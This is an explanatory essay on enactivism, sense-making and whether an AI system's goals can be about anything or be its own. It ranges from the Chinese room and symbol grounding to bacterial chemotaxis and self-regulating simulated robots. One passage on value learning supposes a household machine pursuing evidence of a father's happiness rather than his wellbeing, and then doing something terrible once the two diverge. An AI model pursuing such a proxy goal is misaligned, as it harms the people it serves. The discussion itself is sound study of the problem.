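# Enactivism, sense-making and whether an AI system's goals can be about anything

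## What it means for a goal to be about something

Enactivism is a family of views in philosophy and cognitive science that treat the mind as something a living creature does, through its body and in its surroundings, rather than as a program running in its head. Its best-known claim about meaning is that things matter to a creature because it has to keep itself going and regulates its dealings with the world accordingly. If that is right, a machine that doesn't have to keep itself going may have no goals in the full sense, however purposeful its behaviour looks. This matters to the people who build AI systems, because they want those systems to pursue goals on other people's behalf.

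A thermostat turns the boiler on when the room falls below 20 degrees, so it seems natural to say that its goal is about the temperature of the room and belongs to whoever set the dial. A chess program is a harder case, because it avoids moves that would lose its rook, and an opponent can better predict its moves by supposing that it wants to win. But nothing happens to the program if it loses, and the programmers were the ones who wanted something that wins at chess. A hungry fox looks for food, which is a goal nobody gave it, and it will die if it fails often enough.

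Philosophers and computer scientists disagree even about whether a thermostat has beliefs. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine, if one does so conservatively. He was willing to credit a thermostat with three beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or all right. The philosopher John Searle rejected this view in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He wrote that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that any theory that denies this is false. He admitted that he was asserting the point without arguing for it.

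### Aboutness, original and derived

Intentionality is the technical term for aboutness, the property of being directed at something beyond oneself. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives three examples: a belief about the weather in South Bend is about South Bend, a blue stripe on a map is about a river, and the needle of a fuel gauge is about the petrol in the tank. Intending to do something is only one of many cases of intentionality. The object doesn't have to exist. "Zeus" purports to be about someone, and an alchemist can spend a lifetime looking for the philosopher's stone.

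Being about something involves more than picking out the right objects. Speaks borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Every creature with a heart also has kidneys, so "has a heart" and "has kidneys" are true of the same animals, but they have different meanings. The content of a goal is what the goal is about, and it determines what would count as reaching it. A collector who wants animals with hearts and a collector who wants animals with kidneys will collect the same specimens, and no record of their past behaviour will tell them apart until they find an animal with only one of the two organs.

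Goals also differ from beliefs in what has to change when they don't match the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a customer who shops from a list while a detective follows, writing down what goes into the basket. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the list is wrong, but if the customer's list doesn't match, the mistake is in the shopping. Like the customer's list, a goal sets a standard that the world may fail to meet.

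Maps and fuel gauges are about things too, which is a difficulty for anyone who thinks aboutness is special to minds. The usual response is to distinguish original from derived intentionality. A mental state has original intentionality if its aboutness doesn't come from something else that already has it. The stripe on the map has only derived intentionality, because it stands for the river thanks to the people who draw and read maps. Searle said the same of machines. He argued that we talk of what a door or an adding machine "knows" because "in artifacts we extend our own intentionality", and that such talk is metaphorical and proves nothing.

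Daniel Dennett thought the distinction much less sharp, because whatever original intentionality people have is a product of natural selection. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) starts instead from a method of prediction. We treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. In Dennett's view, if this method reliably predicts much of the thing's behaviour, then it has beliefs and desires, and there is nothing more to having them. A lectern fails this test because we already knew it would stay where it is, so saying that it wants to stay there adds no predictive power.

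A thermostat barely qualifies as having a goal about something, and Dennett explains why. The same control mechanism, connected to different inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it concerns heat in particular. Dennett then imagines giving it an eye that can spot shivering occupants, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition rules out other jobs the mechanism could have done, until only one interpretation fits in practice, though Dennett says never in principle. This is a good account of how a goal's content becomes more specific. It explains less about whether the goal is the thermostat's own, because a thermostat that buys its own fuel could still be heating the house for somebody else.

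### Three questions

It helps, then, to ask three things separately of any system that seems to have a goal.

Whether a goal has content, and if so what, is a separate question from who owns it. The goal may be the system's own, or someone else may have set it or may merely read it into the behaviour. When a waiter carries an order for a mushroom omelette to the kitchen, the order has clear content, but the wish for an omelette is the diner's. A newborn's hunger is plainly the baby's own, though it is hard to say whether it is about milk, the breast or just relief.

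The remaining question is whether content or ownership requires a body that senses and acts in a physical world. People who say it does may mean different things by "body". Some mean cameras and limbs, or anything else that lets a system affect what it senses next. Others mean a body that will fall apart unless its own activity maintains it, which a robot with cameras and limbs could lack.

### The Chinese room and the Chinese dictionary

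Searle made the most famous argument that computers lack content of their own. His target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, even though this isn't stated in the story, because it had general information about what happens in restaurants. Some people said that the program literally understood the story.

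Searle imagines doing the program's job himself. He is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, a language he doesn't know. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and a third batch, with rules for handing certain symbols back. The rules identify the characters only by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", and the symbols he hands back "answers". In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He has everything the program could give a computer, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

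The most common reply is that the man in the room is only one part of the system, and that the whole system (man, rules, scratch paper) understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then contain nothing outside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But his failure to understand it doesn't strictly show that nothing going on inside him does. Searle makes a better point about the burden of proof. The only reason to credit the memorised rules with understanding is that they produce the right answers, and the two sides disagree about whether right answers are enough. He added that a stomach can also be described as processing information, though nobody thinks stomachs understand anything.

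The argument seriously weakens the idea that having a mind is only a matter of running the right program, but it doesn't show that no machine could have a mind. Searle thought that brains are machines, and that whether other materials could do what brains do is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis needs chlorophyll. He did think that connecting the program to a camera and motors would change nothing. But he never said which of the brain's causal powers produce aboutness, so it is hard to know what to look for in a machine.

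The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned the puzzle into a research problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He defined a symbol system as one that manipulates tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes, although people can interpret the whole system as meaning something. He argued that this meaning, like the meaning in a book, is "parasitic" on the meanings in our heads, and asked how meaning could belong to the system itself.

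Suppose you want to learn Chinese and all you have is a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. You look up a character, find more characters, look those up, and eventually come back to where you started. Harnad thought this would be difficult for someone who already speaks another language. Codebreakers manage something like it, but they draw on a first language and knowledge of the world. He thought it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, which he said is closer to the position of a purely symbolic machine.

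Definitions are still useful despite the circle. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) concludes only that at least some words must get their meaning in another way, and asks how many, since a reader could learn all the rest from definitions. Harnad proposed starting with the senses. A system would keep analogue traces of what objects project onto its sensors and learn which features of those traces reliably distinguish, say, horses from everything that might be confused with them. "Horse" could then name whatever has those features. Once a system has a few such names, it can combine them, so someone who can already recognize horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a sentence.

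*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out two differences between Harnad's problem and Searle's argument that matter for current AI, though people often treat the two as the same. Searle was attacking both neural networks and rule-based programs, while Harnad was attacking only rule-based programs. Harnad also thought his problem had a solution, and he expected neural networks to be part of it, as the mechanism that learns the features. Today's language models are neural networks, so his argument doesn't automatically apply to them. But a network that learns only from text is in some ways very like the person with the dictionary, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still describes text as ungrounded.

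Grounding in Harnad's sense answers the question about content. A machine that detects horses very well might have states that really are about horses, but it wouldn't follow that horses mattered to it or that a goal of finding them was its own.

### Enactivism

Enactivists start from ownership. The idea goes back to Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, two Chilean biologists who asked in the early 1970s what makes something alive and coined the word *autopoiesis* (self-production) for their answer. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components that keep it running and set it apart from its surroundings as a unit. The standard example is a cell, whose chemistry builds the membrane that holds that chemistry together. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own parts and relies on people to build and repair it.

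Researchers disagree about how far the idea extends beyond chemistry. Bich and Arnellos (2012) argue in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology* that a system's material matters, not only its abstract organisation. On their view, an autopoietic system is inherently unstable and continually remakes its own parts, which can happen only where things transform one another as molecules do. If they are right, an ordinary computer program is a poor candidate, because its code doesn't decay when it stops running and running it doesn't rebuild the computer.

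Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch introduced the term "enaction" in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They argued that creatures bring forth a world of things that are significant to them, by acting and by building up a history of past actions. They rejected the view that the mind takes in information about a ready-made world and builds representations of it. The book also has an account of aboutness that is already close to a theory of goals. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Enactivism*, it says that action is always "directed toward something that is missing", a situation that doesn't yet exist and that the action may or may not bring about.

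The encyclopedia distinguishes several versions of enactivism. The *autonomy-based* version, which Thompson, Ezequiel Di Paolo and others developed out of the 1991 book, roots the mind in the self-maintenance of living things. *Sensorimotor* enactivism, associated with Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, is a theory of perception on which seeing a tomato as a solid object means having a practical grasp of how its appearance would change if one moved. *Radical* enactivism, due mainly to Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, holds that the most basic kinds of thinking and perceiving have no representational content, and that content comes only with shared practices such as language.

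Most of the challenge to AI comes from the autonomy-based version of enactivism. Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, call a system autonomous when it is a network of precarious processes (ones that would otherwise run down), each depending on others in the network, that together sustain an identifiable individual. This requires much more than working without supervision. Such an individual has something at stake, so things can go well or badly by its own standard. Enactivists call it sense-making when the individual regulates its exchanges with the world by that standard, noticing trouble and heading it off. By contrast, a system that a designer has fully specified, and that cannot regenerate itself by its own actions, "can only follow the laws contained in its design", however lifelike or adaptable it seems.

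This account explains why the fox differs from the thermostat, and it gives us something to look for, which Searle did not. But enactivists distinguish the meaning a creature makes in this way from semantic content, the kind of meaning a sentence has. So sense-making might settle whose goal it is without settling exactly what the goal is about. Critics also do not find the step from "this system maintains itself" to "things matter to it" obvious, so it needs an argument.

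### Language models, reinforcement learners and value learning

A language model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that engineers train to predict text. The training software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives the network a sequence of them. The network then assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "the soup was too", a good model assigns fairly high probabilities to "hot" and "salty" and almost none to "Tuesday". If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. The software adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Engineers then train the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, which turns it into an assistant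 that follows instructions and carries out tasks.

Much of that later stage is reinforcement learning, which also has a long history outside language. A reinforcement learner receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. It usually aims to maximise a sum of rewards over time, *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ and so on, where *r*₀ is the first reward, *r*₁ the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A chess program can learn this way from millions of games, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The designers choose those numbers because they want the program to win at chess, but there is nothing about kings or checkmate in the number 1.

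Nobody has managed to write down what people value in a form that could safely be given to a powerful machine to maximise, though some goals, such as winning at chess, are easy to define. Value learning tries to have the machine infer people's values from what they choose, say and correct. In a modest version that is already routine, raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the assistant trains on those predictions.

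Suppose a woman asks a household machine to look after her father's happiness. She cares about how her father's life is going, but the machine has only evidence of that: his face on a camera, his remarks, and her own approval when she checks in. As with the two collectors and their animals, a machine whose goal was about the evidence could behave for years just like one whose goal was about the father. It could then do something terrible once the evidence no longer matched how his life was going. Alignment researchers use the term "pointers problem" for the problem of connecting a machine's goal to the things people care about when those things are part of people's picture of the world but not of the machine's data.

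She may not need the goal to be the machine's own, just as nobody needs a thermostat to care about warmth. But unlike a thermostat, which never has to work out what warmth is, this machine would have to work out what counts as happiness for her father in situations that neither of them foresaw. It is much less clear whether a system can do that with borrowed aboutness alone, and an enactivist has reason to doubt it.

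## A bacterium swimming towards sugar

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. When they all turn one way, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line. When some of them reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles until it points in a new, random direction. The cell moves towards sugar just by changing how often it tumbles. Its chemistry compares the concentration around it now with the concentration a few seconds ago. If the concentration is rising, the cell tumbles less often and keeps going the same way for longer. If it isn't, the cell soon tumbles and sets off in another direction. After a while it will probably be somewhere with more sugar.

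Enactivists' standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar, which biologists call chemotaxis. The bacterium has no nervous system and no designer, yet its behaviour is hard to describe without saying that it is looking for food. If the need to keep itself going can give anything a goal of its own, it should give the bacterium one.

### Metabolism and natural purposes

Immanuel Kant thought people cannot make sense of even a blade of grass without thinking of it in terms of purposes. He never settled whether the purposes are really in the grass or only in the way human minds have to judge it. Most modern biologists treat talk of purpose as shorthand for the fact that natural selection has left organisms with parts that look designed for a job. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) defended the stronger view that purpose is a real feature of organisms and comes from the way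 a living thing produces itself.

They took much of this from the philosopher Hans Jonas, a student of Martin Heidegger. Unlike a stone, which lasts because its matter stays in place, a bacterium lasts by replacing its matter. It takes in molecules, builds some into itself, breaks others down for energy and expels the rest. Its organisation lasts, but only because matter keeps passing through it. Jonas wrote that if an organism ever became identical with the sum of its matter, it would have stopped living.

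Jonas saw both a freedom and a need in this. Unlike the stone, the bacterium doesn't depend on any particular molecules, but it must always get hold of new ones. Existing is therefore something the bacterium does and can fail to do, and Jonas thought this was how purpose entered nature. He also thought we are in a good position to recognise that purpose, because we are alive and know from the inside what it is to need things. This second reason for seeing purpose in the bacterium is weaker, since people readily see striving in storms and car engines too.

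Weber and Varela combined Jonas's idea with the theory of autopoiesis. Because a cell produces itself, it is an individual whether or not anyone defines its boundary. But it will stop being one if its reactions stop, so some conditions let it continue and others don't. That difference gives the cell a norm, a standard by which things can go well or badly for it. Things that affect the cell can be good or bad by this norm, which gives them a significance for the cell that they don't have in themselves.

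Weber and Varela use the example of sugar, which comes from an earlier paper of Varela's. Sucrose has many chemical properties, such as forming gradients in water and being able to cross a cell membrane, but being food is not one of them. It is food only for a cell whose metabolism can use it. Weber and Varela call the physical influences on an organism its environment. They call the same surroundings its world when describing how those surroundings matter to the organism's survival.

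The point about food is true, but it proves little by itself. A piece of metal is likewise a key only in relation to a lock that it fits, and nobody concludes that the lock has a point of view. The difference has to come from the norm. The cell will fall apart if it doesn't get sugar, whereas nothing happens to a lock without a key. So the argument depends largely on whether self-production supplies a norm, and on what kind.

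### More sugar and enough sugar

Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-production supplies a norm, but one that is too crude. An autopoietic system either keeps producing itself or it doesn't. The range of states in which it can continue to exist is its viability set. If a bacterium can live on a weak sugar solution, it is inside the set in either a weak solution or a strong one, and self-production alone gives no sense in which it is better off in one than the other. Yet the bacterium swims from the weak solution towards the strong one. A cell may also survive damage just because it is tough. Its usual reactions patch the membrane, and nothing in the cell responds to the danger as a danger.

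Di Paolo called the missing ingredient adaptivity. A system is adaptive if it can, at least in some circumstances, regulate its own states and its dealings with its surroundings so that, when it is close enough to the edge of its viability set:

1. it distinguishes tendencies that would carry it towards the edge from tendencies that would carry it away, and responds to them differently; and
2. as a result, it weakens or reverses the dangerous tendencies before they can carry it over.

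Suppose that a cell has a reserve of 30 units of energy, burns one unit a minute, and dies when the reserve runs out. Without food, it lives for 30 minutes. Two such cells are in water without sugar, with richer water nearby. The drifting cell has no way to detect that its reserve is falling. In the regulating cell, once the reserve has dropped to 15 and is still falling, the chemistry that controls the flagella changes and the cell starts swimming up the sugar gradient. It takes five minutes to reach the richer water, where it absorbs three units a minute and still burns one.

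| Minute | Reserve of the drifting cell | Reserve of the regulating cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 30 | 0 (dead) | 30 |

At minute 20 both cells are alive and have the same reserve, so neither the all-or-nothing norm nor their energy levels distinguish them. But the drifting cell is losing a unit a minute and is ten minutes from the edge of viability, while the regulating cell is gaining two a minute. Di Paolo's definition depends on the direction of change, so it gives a clear sense in which things can be getting worse for a cell that is still viable.

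The steady loss of one unit a minute represents the cell's precariousness. A cell that lost nothing could stay at 30 units forever without doing anything.

A cell could also have the figures in the right-hand column without being adaptive. If a current swept the drifting cell into the richer water at minute 20, it too would have 30 units at minute 30, but only by luck. To tell the lucky cell from the regulating one, a biologist would have to find out what makes each cell move, or put each back in poor water and see whether it reaches richer water again.

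Barandiaran and Moreno (2008) argue in *Adaptivity* that an adaptive system needs a mechanism the biologist can look for, a regulatory subsystem that is partly independent of the processes it regulates and can switch between different ways of keeping the system going. They also insist that the system must generate the goal itself. A robot steered around hazards by remote control isn't adaptive, since the adaptivity lies in the person steering it. A target-seeking missile also fails this requirement because, although it corrects its own errors, someone else chose its target.

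### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde built adaptivity into a definition of agency. They complained that most researchers in robotics and AI talk about agents without explaining what makes something an agent. One well-known AI textbook, for instance, counts as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors, which leaves the reader to decide what perceiving and acting are. Their own definition has three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

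An agent must be an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings. The gas in a bottle fails this condition because only the bottle holds it together. A desk, pen and lamp also fail, because they make up a workplace only when someone chooses to call them one. If an agent always needed an observer to say where it ended, the observer, who is also an agent, would need another observer, and so on. Barandiaran and colleagues look instead for a network of processes that sustain one another, such as the reactions inside a bacterium. The sugar in the water affects these reactions but isn't part of the network, since it would still be there without the bacterium.

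An agent must also be the source of its activity, which is what they mean by interactional asymmetry. Supplying the energy can't be the test, because a gliding bird is acting even though the wind does nearly all the work. Nor can the test be a purely statistical one of whether changes in the agent come before changes in its surroundings. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way once they are in the air. But the diver changed the terms of the interaction by jumping. In the paper's notation, slightly simplified, the state of the agent, *S*, and the state of the environment, *E*, each change in a way that depends on both:

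d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

These two equations don't distinguish an agent from its environment. But they hold only under certain background conditions, and the agent sometimes changes one of those conditions, *p*, in a way that depends on its own state: Δ*p* = *H*(*S*). For the bacterium, *S* could be its internal chemistry, *E* the sugar around it and *p* how often it tumbles. In this sense, a cell acts when it changes how often it tumbles, but not when it swells because water seeps in through its membrane.

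Finally, the activity must succeed or fail by a norm that comes from the system itself. The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease comes from the person's own body, but it isn't an attempt at anything, so it can't succeed or fail. When a cat pulls her kitten close in winter, the warmth satisfies a norm of the kitten's, but the cat is the one acting. The bacterium both acts and has a norm for its action, because its swimming helps maintain the processes that enable it to swim, and may fail to do so. In cases as simple as this, Barandiaran and colleagues use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably. They don't think an agent has to be alive, since habits or patterns of brain activity might also sustain one another in the right way.

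They are careful to specify a bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism. This matters because the best-known receptors of *E. coli* respond to molecules outside the cell and not to its reserve. Biologists have known since the 1960s that *E. coli* will swim towards some sugar-like molecules that it can't use. But it also has receptors that respond to changes in its energy supply, and these make it much more like the regulating cell in the example.

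According to a footnote in *Defining Agency*, a subsystem that regulates by a fixed rule, whatever state the agent is in, is really an external constraint on the agent. The regulatory subsystem that Barandiaran and Moreno ask for is compatible with this, provided the state of the rest of the cell affects how the subsystem works. But a bacterium that chased sugar by a fixed rule would fail the definition, however well it fed itself. This complicates the standard example, because whether a given species qualifies depends on details of its chemistry.

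### Candle flames and closed loops

Maturana, who developed the original theory of autopoiesis with Varela, drew no such conclusions from it. He thought that living things, like everything else in nature, simply do what their structure makes them do. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, argue that enactivists' usual reasons for going beyond Maturana's view don't work, though they don't try to prove him right.

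Villalobos and Ward start from a loop that enactivists themselves emphasise, in which the bacterium's movement depends on what it senses and what it senses depends on how it moves. An observer can start describing the loop at either sensing or moving, but the loop itself has no beginning or end. It doesn't point towards anything, so it can't explain why the bacterium should be directed at the sugar. The bacterium's selective response to sugar doesn't explain this either. A candle flame needs oxygen and not nitrogen, but nobody says that it seeks or values oxygen. A closed loop and a selective response might produce a purpose together, but they think that anyone who believes this needs to explain how.

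Abramova and Villalobos (2015), in *The Apparent (Ur-)Intentionality of Living Beings and the Game of Content*, add more awkward cases. An iron bowl reacts selectively with water and oxygen and keeps its shape as it rusts. Water heated from below can settle into a regular pattern of rising and sinking currents, which lasts as long as the heat does. Flames and stars even help to sustain the reactions that keep them going. If enactivists don't want to say that stars are directed at anything, they need a principled way to distinguish things that are directed at something from things that aren't.

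Adaptivity could supply one, and Villalobos and Ward explicitly leave it out of their discussion. A candle flame melts the wax it burns, so it helps to keep itself going. But when the wax runs low, the flame only shrinks, and nothing in it counteracts the shortage. Abramova and Villalobos call the rusting bowl adaptive, but they are using Maturana's definition, on which anything that keeps its organisation while its structure changes is adapting. The bowl does nothing to slow the rust, so it isn't adaptive in Di Paolo's sense.

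An enactivist can also deny that all parts of the loop are alike. The enzymes and the membrane exist only because the rest of the cell keeps producing them, which isn't true of the sugar. This difference comes from the cell's metabolism, not from the loop of sensing and moving, so Villalobos and Ward could accept it without giving up their argument.

These replies explain fairly well why a bacterium differs from a flame. Precariousness provides a standard that no observer chose, and adaptivity makes the cell's behaviour depend on how well it is meeting that standard. A critic could still describe all this as chemistry that tends to keep itself going, and ask why continuing should be *good* for the cell. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, answers with the large claim about causation that, in agents, norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. A more modest answer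 is that "good for the cell" means only what the cell's own regulation works towards and may fail to achieve.

The modest answer leaves out much of what Jonas wanted. Weber and Varela wrote of "desire" and of a subjective perspective even in the simplest organisms. Kee (2018), in *Phenomenology and Naturalism in Autopoietic and Radical Enactivism*, defends the idea of sense-making but would restrict it to creatures that can feel. Kee thinks enactivists are partly to blame for the idea's obscurity, because they followed Jonas in applying the same terms to bacteria and to animals with experiences. But on the modest answer, a goal that nobody else set can still be the bacterium's own, even if the bacterium doesn't care about anything.

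### Norms that only forbid

The philosopher Nathaniel Barrett raises a different worry in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*. Barrett argues that the norms enactivists describe only count against states in which the system would cease to exist, and don't rank the states in which it is safe. If one cell is holding steady at 30 units and another at 25, neither is heading towards death, so by these norms neither is better off. Barrett adds that, by Di Paolo's definition, whatever a cell does while it is safe apparently isn't behaviour. A cell may come out of a crisis better organised than before, but only by chance, because it was only getting back to safety.

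A fairly good reply in the bacterium's case is that food can run out. A cell with 30 units would survive a famine of 28 minutes and a cell with 25 would not, so even a norm that only forbids dying gives a reason to prefer the larger reserve. But this reply goes slightly beyond Di Paolo's definition, which covers tendencies that are already under way when the cell is close enough to the limit of what it can survive. An enactivist who gives this reply also has to count dangers that haven't yet begun.

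It is much harder to see how avoiding trouble could explain enjoying music or wanting to learn something new. Weber and Varela seem to have wanted their theory to cover more than survival. They quote Jonas's remark that if permanence were all that mattered, life should never have started. Barrett finds it unclear whether their theory justifies going beyond survival.

Later enactivists have suggested that one organism can contain several self-sustaining identities, so a person might have to maintain habits or a social role as well as a body. Barandiaran and colleagues also allow that an agent may respond to a tension that doesn't directly threaten its existence. Barrett agrees that extra identities make the theory richer, but each one still adds only a new set of things to avoid. That may be all a bacterium needs, but it means the goal enactivists have justified attributing to it is closer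 to "don't starve" than to "get sugar".

### What the bacterium is after

Companies grow modified *E. coli* in tanks to make insulin. Making insulin is the companies' goal, and the bacteria would be no worse off if nobody collected it. But the bacteria still need food, and they will starve like any other bacteria if the supply fails. So even an organism that people have altered and put to work can have a goal of its own, alongside the one they gave it.

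It is harder to say what that goal is about, because the bacterium's behaviour usually fits "sugar", "energy", "staying alive" and "more of whatever binds to the receptors" equally well. The goal can't be about a place, because, as Barandiaran and colleagues point out, the bacterium has no access to space. Someone watching through a microscope can think of the sugar as being in a particular direction, but the cell detects only a quantity that rises and falls as it swims and tumbles.

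Philosophers usually discuss this problem with frogs, which snap at flies and at other small dark moving things. They ask whether the frog's brain represents a fly, a moving dot or food. The radical enactivists Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), think that the frog doesn't need to represent any of them. They accept that natural selection can explain why a creature's activity is directed at some things and not others, and they call those things its targets. But they deny that a creature like the frog specifies its targets in a way that could be true or accurate. A frog that snaps at a pellet has failed to get food, and they see no need to add that it believed something false.

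Supporters of teleosemantics, the theory that selection or learning can give a state its content, think this concedes too little. In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain write that the objection requires content to be capable of truth and to present a thing under one description rather than another. They point out that the objection works only if teleosemantics has to meet both requirements and can't.

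The neuroscientist Eric Thomson put a harder case to Hutto and Myin in a comment on their online summary of the book. A young songbird listens to an adult's song, may go for months without singing, and then gradually corrects its babble until it matches what it heard. Thomson thought this makes no sense unless the bird has stored a representation of the song to compare its efforts with. Myin replied that hearing the song changes the bird's brain, and that these changes can guide its later learning without being about the song. The songbird is a good reason to doubt that all creatures without language lack content. It gives very little reason to think that a bacterium has content, because a bacterium's memory lasts a few seconds and covers little more than whether a concentration has gone up or down.

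Autonomy-based enactivists can agree with Hutto and Myin about content. Evan Thompson, for example, describes the directedness of living things as a feature of what they do rather than of states with content. They disagree more about whether a cell brings meaning into the world, an idea Hutto and Myin find obscure. Abramova and Villalobos think even Hutto and Myin attribute too much to organisms, because directedness without content is still something observers project onto them.

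The bacterium's norm of staying alive does rule out one account of its goal, that it is to get more of whatever binds to its receptors. Suppose that a biologist puts *E. coli* in a gradient of a sugar-like molecule that it can't use. The cell climbs the gradient and achieves that goal, but its energy reserve keeps falling, so by the norm it is failing. Sugar, energy and survival are much harder to separate as possible goals, because for a hungry bacterium they normally come together, like hearts and kidneys in Quine's example. Failing is also not the same as being wrong. Hutto and Myin can say that the bacterium starves without being mistaken about anything, and nothing in the enactive argument shows otherwise.

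## Simulated robots that maintain themselves or their habits

A bacterium's senses guide its movement, and its movement changes what it senses. It also has a metabolism that will fail if this loop doesn't bring in food. Enactivists appeal to both the loop and the metabolism when they credit the bacterium with a goal of its own, so it is hard to tell from the bacterium whether the loop alone would be enough. Engineers can build robots that have the loop but no metabolism.

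### A camera and motors

Searle considered robots in 1980, when he answered objections to his Chinese room. One objection was that the program might understand its symbols if it ran inside a robot with a television camera and with arms and legs that it controlled. The robot could walk up to a hamburger and pick it up, which would connect its symbol for "hamburger" to hamburgers. Searle replied by imagining himself inside the robot, following the rules as before. Some of the Chinese characters he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out make the motors turn, but he doesn't know this and has no idea what the robot is looking at or doing. He added that anyone who brings in the camera and motors has already conceded that understanding takes more than running a program.

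This has the same weakness as his answer about memorising the rules, because the man's failure to understand may not show that the whole robot fails to understand. Harnad thought sensors were exactly what the symbols lacked, and many roboticists agreed. From the late 1980s, Rodney Brooks and others built robots that reacted directly to what they sensed instead of consulting an internal map. Rolf Pfeifer, a leader of this movement, wrote that for such robots symbol grounding was "really not an issue".

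Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, argue that these robots still lacked purposes of their own. They follow Di Paolo, who held that a feedback loop can embody a purpose without generating it. A robot needs the loop to act purposefully, but the purpose may still be the designer's. One of their examples is a robot with two extra inputs that its designer, Domenico Parisi, described as hunger and thirst. These inputs affect where the robot goes, but it would have behaved in exactly the same way if Parisi had called them "blue" and "green". Froese and Ziemke think that saying the robot wants to drink is only a metaphor.

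Froese and Ziemke's other example is a robot that has to keep moving around a table without falling off. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, who came up with the example, counted the robot as cognitive because it uses what it senses to stay within these limits. Froese and Ziemke add a rule that the robot must stay on the left half of the table. The robot now fails whenever it crosses the middle, though it hasn't changed and only the experimenter cares. The edge is a slightly better limit than the middle because a fall might smash the robot, but a fall would also smash a vase, and nobody thinks a vase has the goal of staying on the table.

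Froese and Ziemke take their diagnosis from Jonas. A machine with a feedback mechanism exists whether or not the mechanism is running, but an organism has to keep going to exist. They conclude that only an organism has anything to be concerned about.

### Two requirements for a machine

Froese and Ziemke turn this into two requirements for what they call enactive AI:

- *Constitutive autonomy*: the system must be able to generate its own identity as a system, at some level of description.
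- *Adaptivity*: it must be able to regulate its sensing and acting in relation to a limit on the states in which it can continue.

They think sense-making needs both. They don't claim that the two together are enough to make something an intentional agent, and they expect the list of requirements to grow.

Froese and Ziemke call constitutive autonomy the hard problem of enactive AI, because the usual ways of making a robot seem to rule it out. An engineer who assembles a robot has already decided what belongs to it. Artificial evolution, in which a computer varies a population of designs and keeps those that score best, still needs initial designs and a person to choose how they are scored. Froese and Ziemke would like engineers to design an environment instead and let an agent assemble itself there.

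Adaptivity is much easier to build if the designer can choose the limit. A robot can monitor its battery and go to the charger when the charge is low. But if it doesn't get there in time, it stops until someone recharges it, and it is still the same robot.

Chris Melhuish and colleagues built EcoBot-II, a robot powered by fuel cells in which microbes turned unrefined biomass into electricity. Froese and Ziemke imagine a version that gathers enough biomass to keep itself foraging. The robot and its microbes would then depend on each other, since the foraging would keep alive the microbes that power it. Froese and Ziemke still agree with Melhuish and colleagues that this would be a symbiosis of robot and microbes, not a robot with a metabolism. The microbes produce themselves, but the robot does not produce its own wheels or frame.

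### A robot with its eyes swapped

People who put on goggles that distort their vision make mistakes at first, but many eventually adapt. Natural selection can't have prepared anyone for the goggles, so the ability probably comes from something more general. One possible explanation comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, who thought that an organism keeps certain internal quantities within bounds, and that when one goes out of bounds, the organism changes how it works until the quantity comes back.

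In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), Di Paolo tried the idea on a simulated robot. The robot had light sensors on its left and right and had to approach lights that appeared one after another in different places. A network of simulated neurons connected the sensors to the motors. Each neuron's firing rate changed continuously, depending on its inputs and the strength of the connections that carried them.

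Each neuron also had a range of acceptable firing rates. While its rate stayed in this range, its incoming connections didn't change. If it fired too fast or too slowly, a rule kept changing the strength of those connections until the rate was back in range. Di Paolo used artificial evolution to find the rules, selecting robots that were good at reaching the lights and also kept their neurons within range.

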